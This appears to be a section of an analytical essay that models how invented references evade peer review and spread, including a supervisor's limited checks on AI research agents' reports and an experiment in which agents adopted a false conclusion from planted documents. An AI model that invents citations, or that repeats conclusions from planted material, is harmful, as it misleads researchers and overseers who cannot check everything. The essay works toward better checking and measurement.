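Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of fakes survive, which allows a rough estimate of how much reviewers check. If each paper has three reviewers who work independently (assumed), each catches about 5% of fakes, as they would by looking up two of 40 references at random. In Xu and colleagues' survey, seven of 30 reviewers said they check references carefully. If that meant looking up every reference, a panel of three would include such a reviewer more than half the time, and far fewer fakes would survive. Careful checking therefore probably seldom includes searching for the cited work, though the comparison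 is loose because the survey covers computer scientists and the survival rate covers biology.

### More submissions and AI-written reports

Reviewers will have less time per paper if AI helps authors write more papers. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, had 1,665 entries. The conference's programme committee says earlier editions drew about 800 submissions.

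Suppose a conference receives 800 submissions with 40 references each, 5% of the submissions contain one fake reference, and reviewers have time to look up 3,200 references, or four per paper. They would find about four of the 40 fakes. With 1,665 submissions and the same total time, they could look up only about two references per paper. They would still find about four fakes, but out of 83, so the number they miss would rise from 36 to 79. When the total time for checking is fixed, almost every additional fake gets through. Nothing suggests that STOC's submissions contain fakes at this rate, and a conference can recruit more reviewers, but the arithmetic applies to any overseer whose workload grows faster than the available time.

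A supervisor who reads reports by AI research agents is in this position. Suppose a report has 100 references, of which one is invented and eight are real but do not support the claim. These numbers are assumed, with the eight based on the human rate of major errors. If an existence check takes two minutes and a support check takes 15 (also assumed), the supervisor can do 30 existence checks or four support checks in an hour. The existence checks have a 30% chance of finding the invented reference, and the support checks have a 29% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Either way, the supervisor will probably find nothing and may conclude that the references are sound.

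Better tools would help the supervisor more than a longer working day would. Software can look up all 100 titles, and people can examine the few it can't match. If the report also shows an exact extract from each source, and we assume that reading one takes a minute, the supervisor can compare 60 claims with their extracts in the hour. Those 60 would include about five of the eight bad citations, which the supervisor could catch if the extracts reveal the problem. These checks would not expose a source that relies on an invented one, as the review in the drug example does.

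Reports can also become sources for other reports. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with planted documents, agents that could find one misleading document adopted its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports. If two later agents find each report that repeats the conclusion and respond in the same way (assumed), the reproduction number is

2 × 0.547 ≈ 1.09

which is above 1, so the conclusion would continue to spread. With a second agent checking the finished report, the lowest rate in the experiment was 20%. At that rate k is 0.4, and one report leads to only 1.7 in total, including itself. The assumption that later agents find the reports matters as much as the adoption rate. An organisation that stores its agents' reports in the collection they search makes it more likely, and could reduce the risk by having agents cite only the sources that those reports used.

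### Which inputs matter most

At the measured survival rates, about 67 of 100 invented references in submitted manuscripts reach print. These lead to 78 appearances in the "rarely copied" case and 336 in the "often copied" case, a more than fourfold difference. If moderators and reviewers caught nothing, each total would rise by only half.

An increase in copying has a larger effect the closer k is to 1. If authors become 10% more likely to copy a reference, the expected number of appearances rises by less than 2% when k starts at 0.14, but by 67%, from 5 to 8.3, when k starts at 0.8. Checking by later authors also helps most with references that many people are likely to copy, and a search engine may already list those references as real.

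The little evidence on repeated references suggests that k is low. If so, most invented references stay in the paper where they first appeared, and the total depends mainly on how many authors check a chatbot's output before they submit. It also depends on the first paper's influence. A claim in a widely read review can reach ten papers, although the average borrowed claim hardly spreads beyond the first.

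Researchers could measure k directly by searching the full text of later papers for the hundreds of titles from the audits that people have already confirmed do not exist. Comparing the authors, volume and page numbers would separate copies from new inventions. A second search, for papers that cite the affected paper for the same claim, would be slower because people would have to read the citing sentences, but it would replace the most uncertain assumed number in the drug example.
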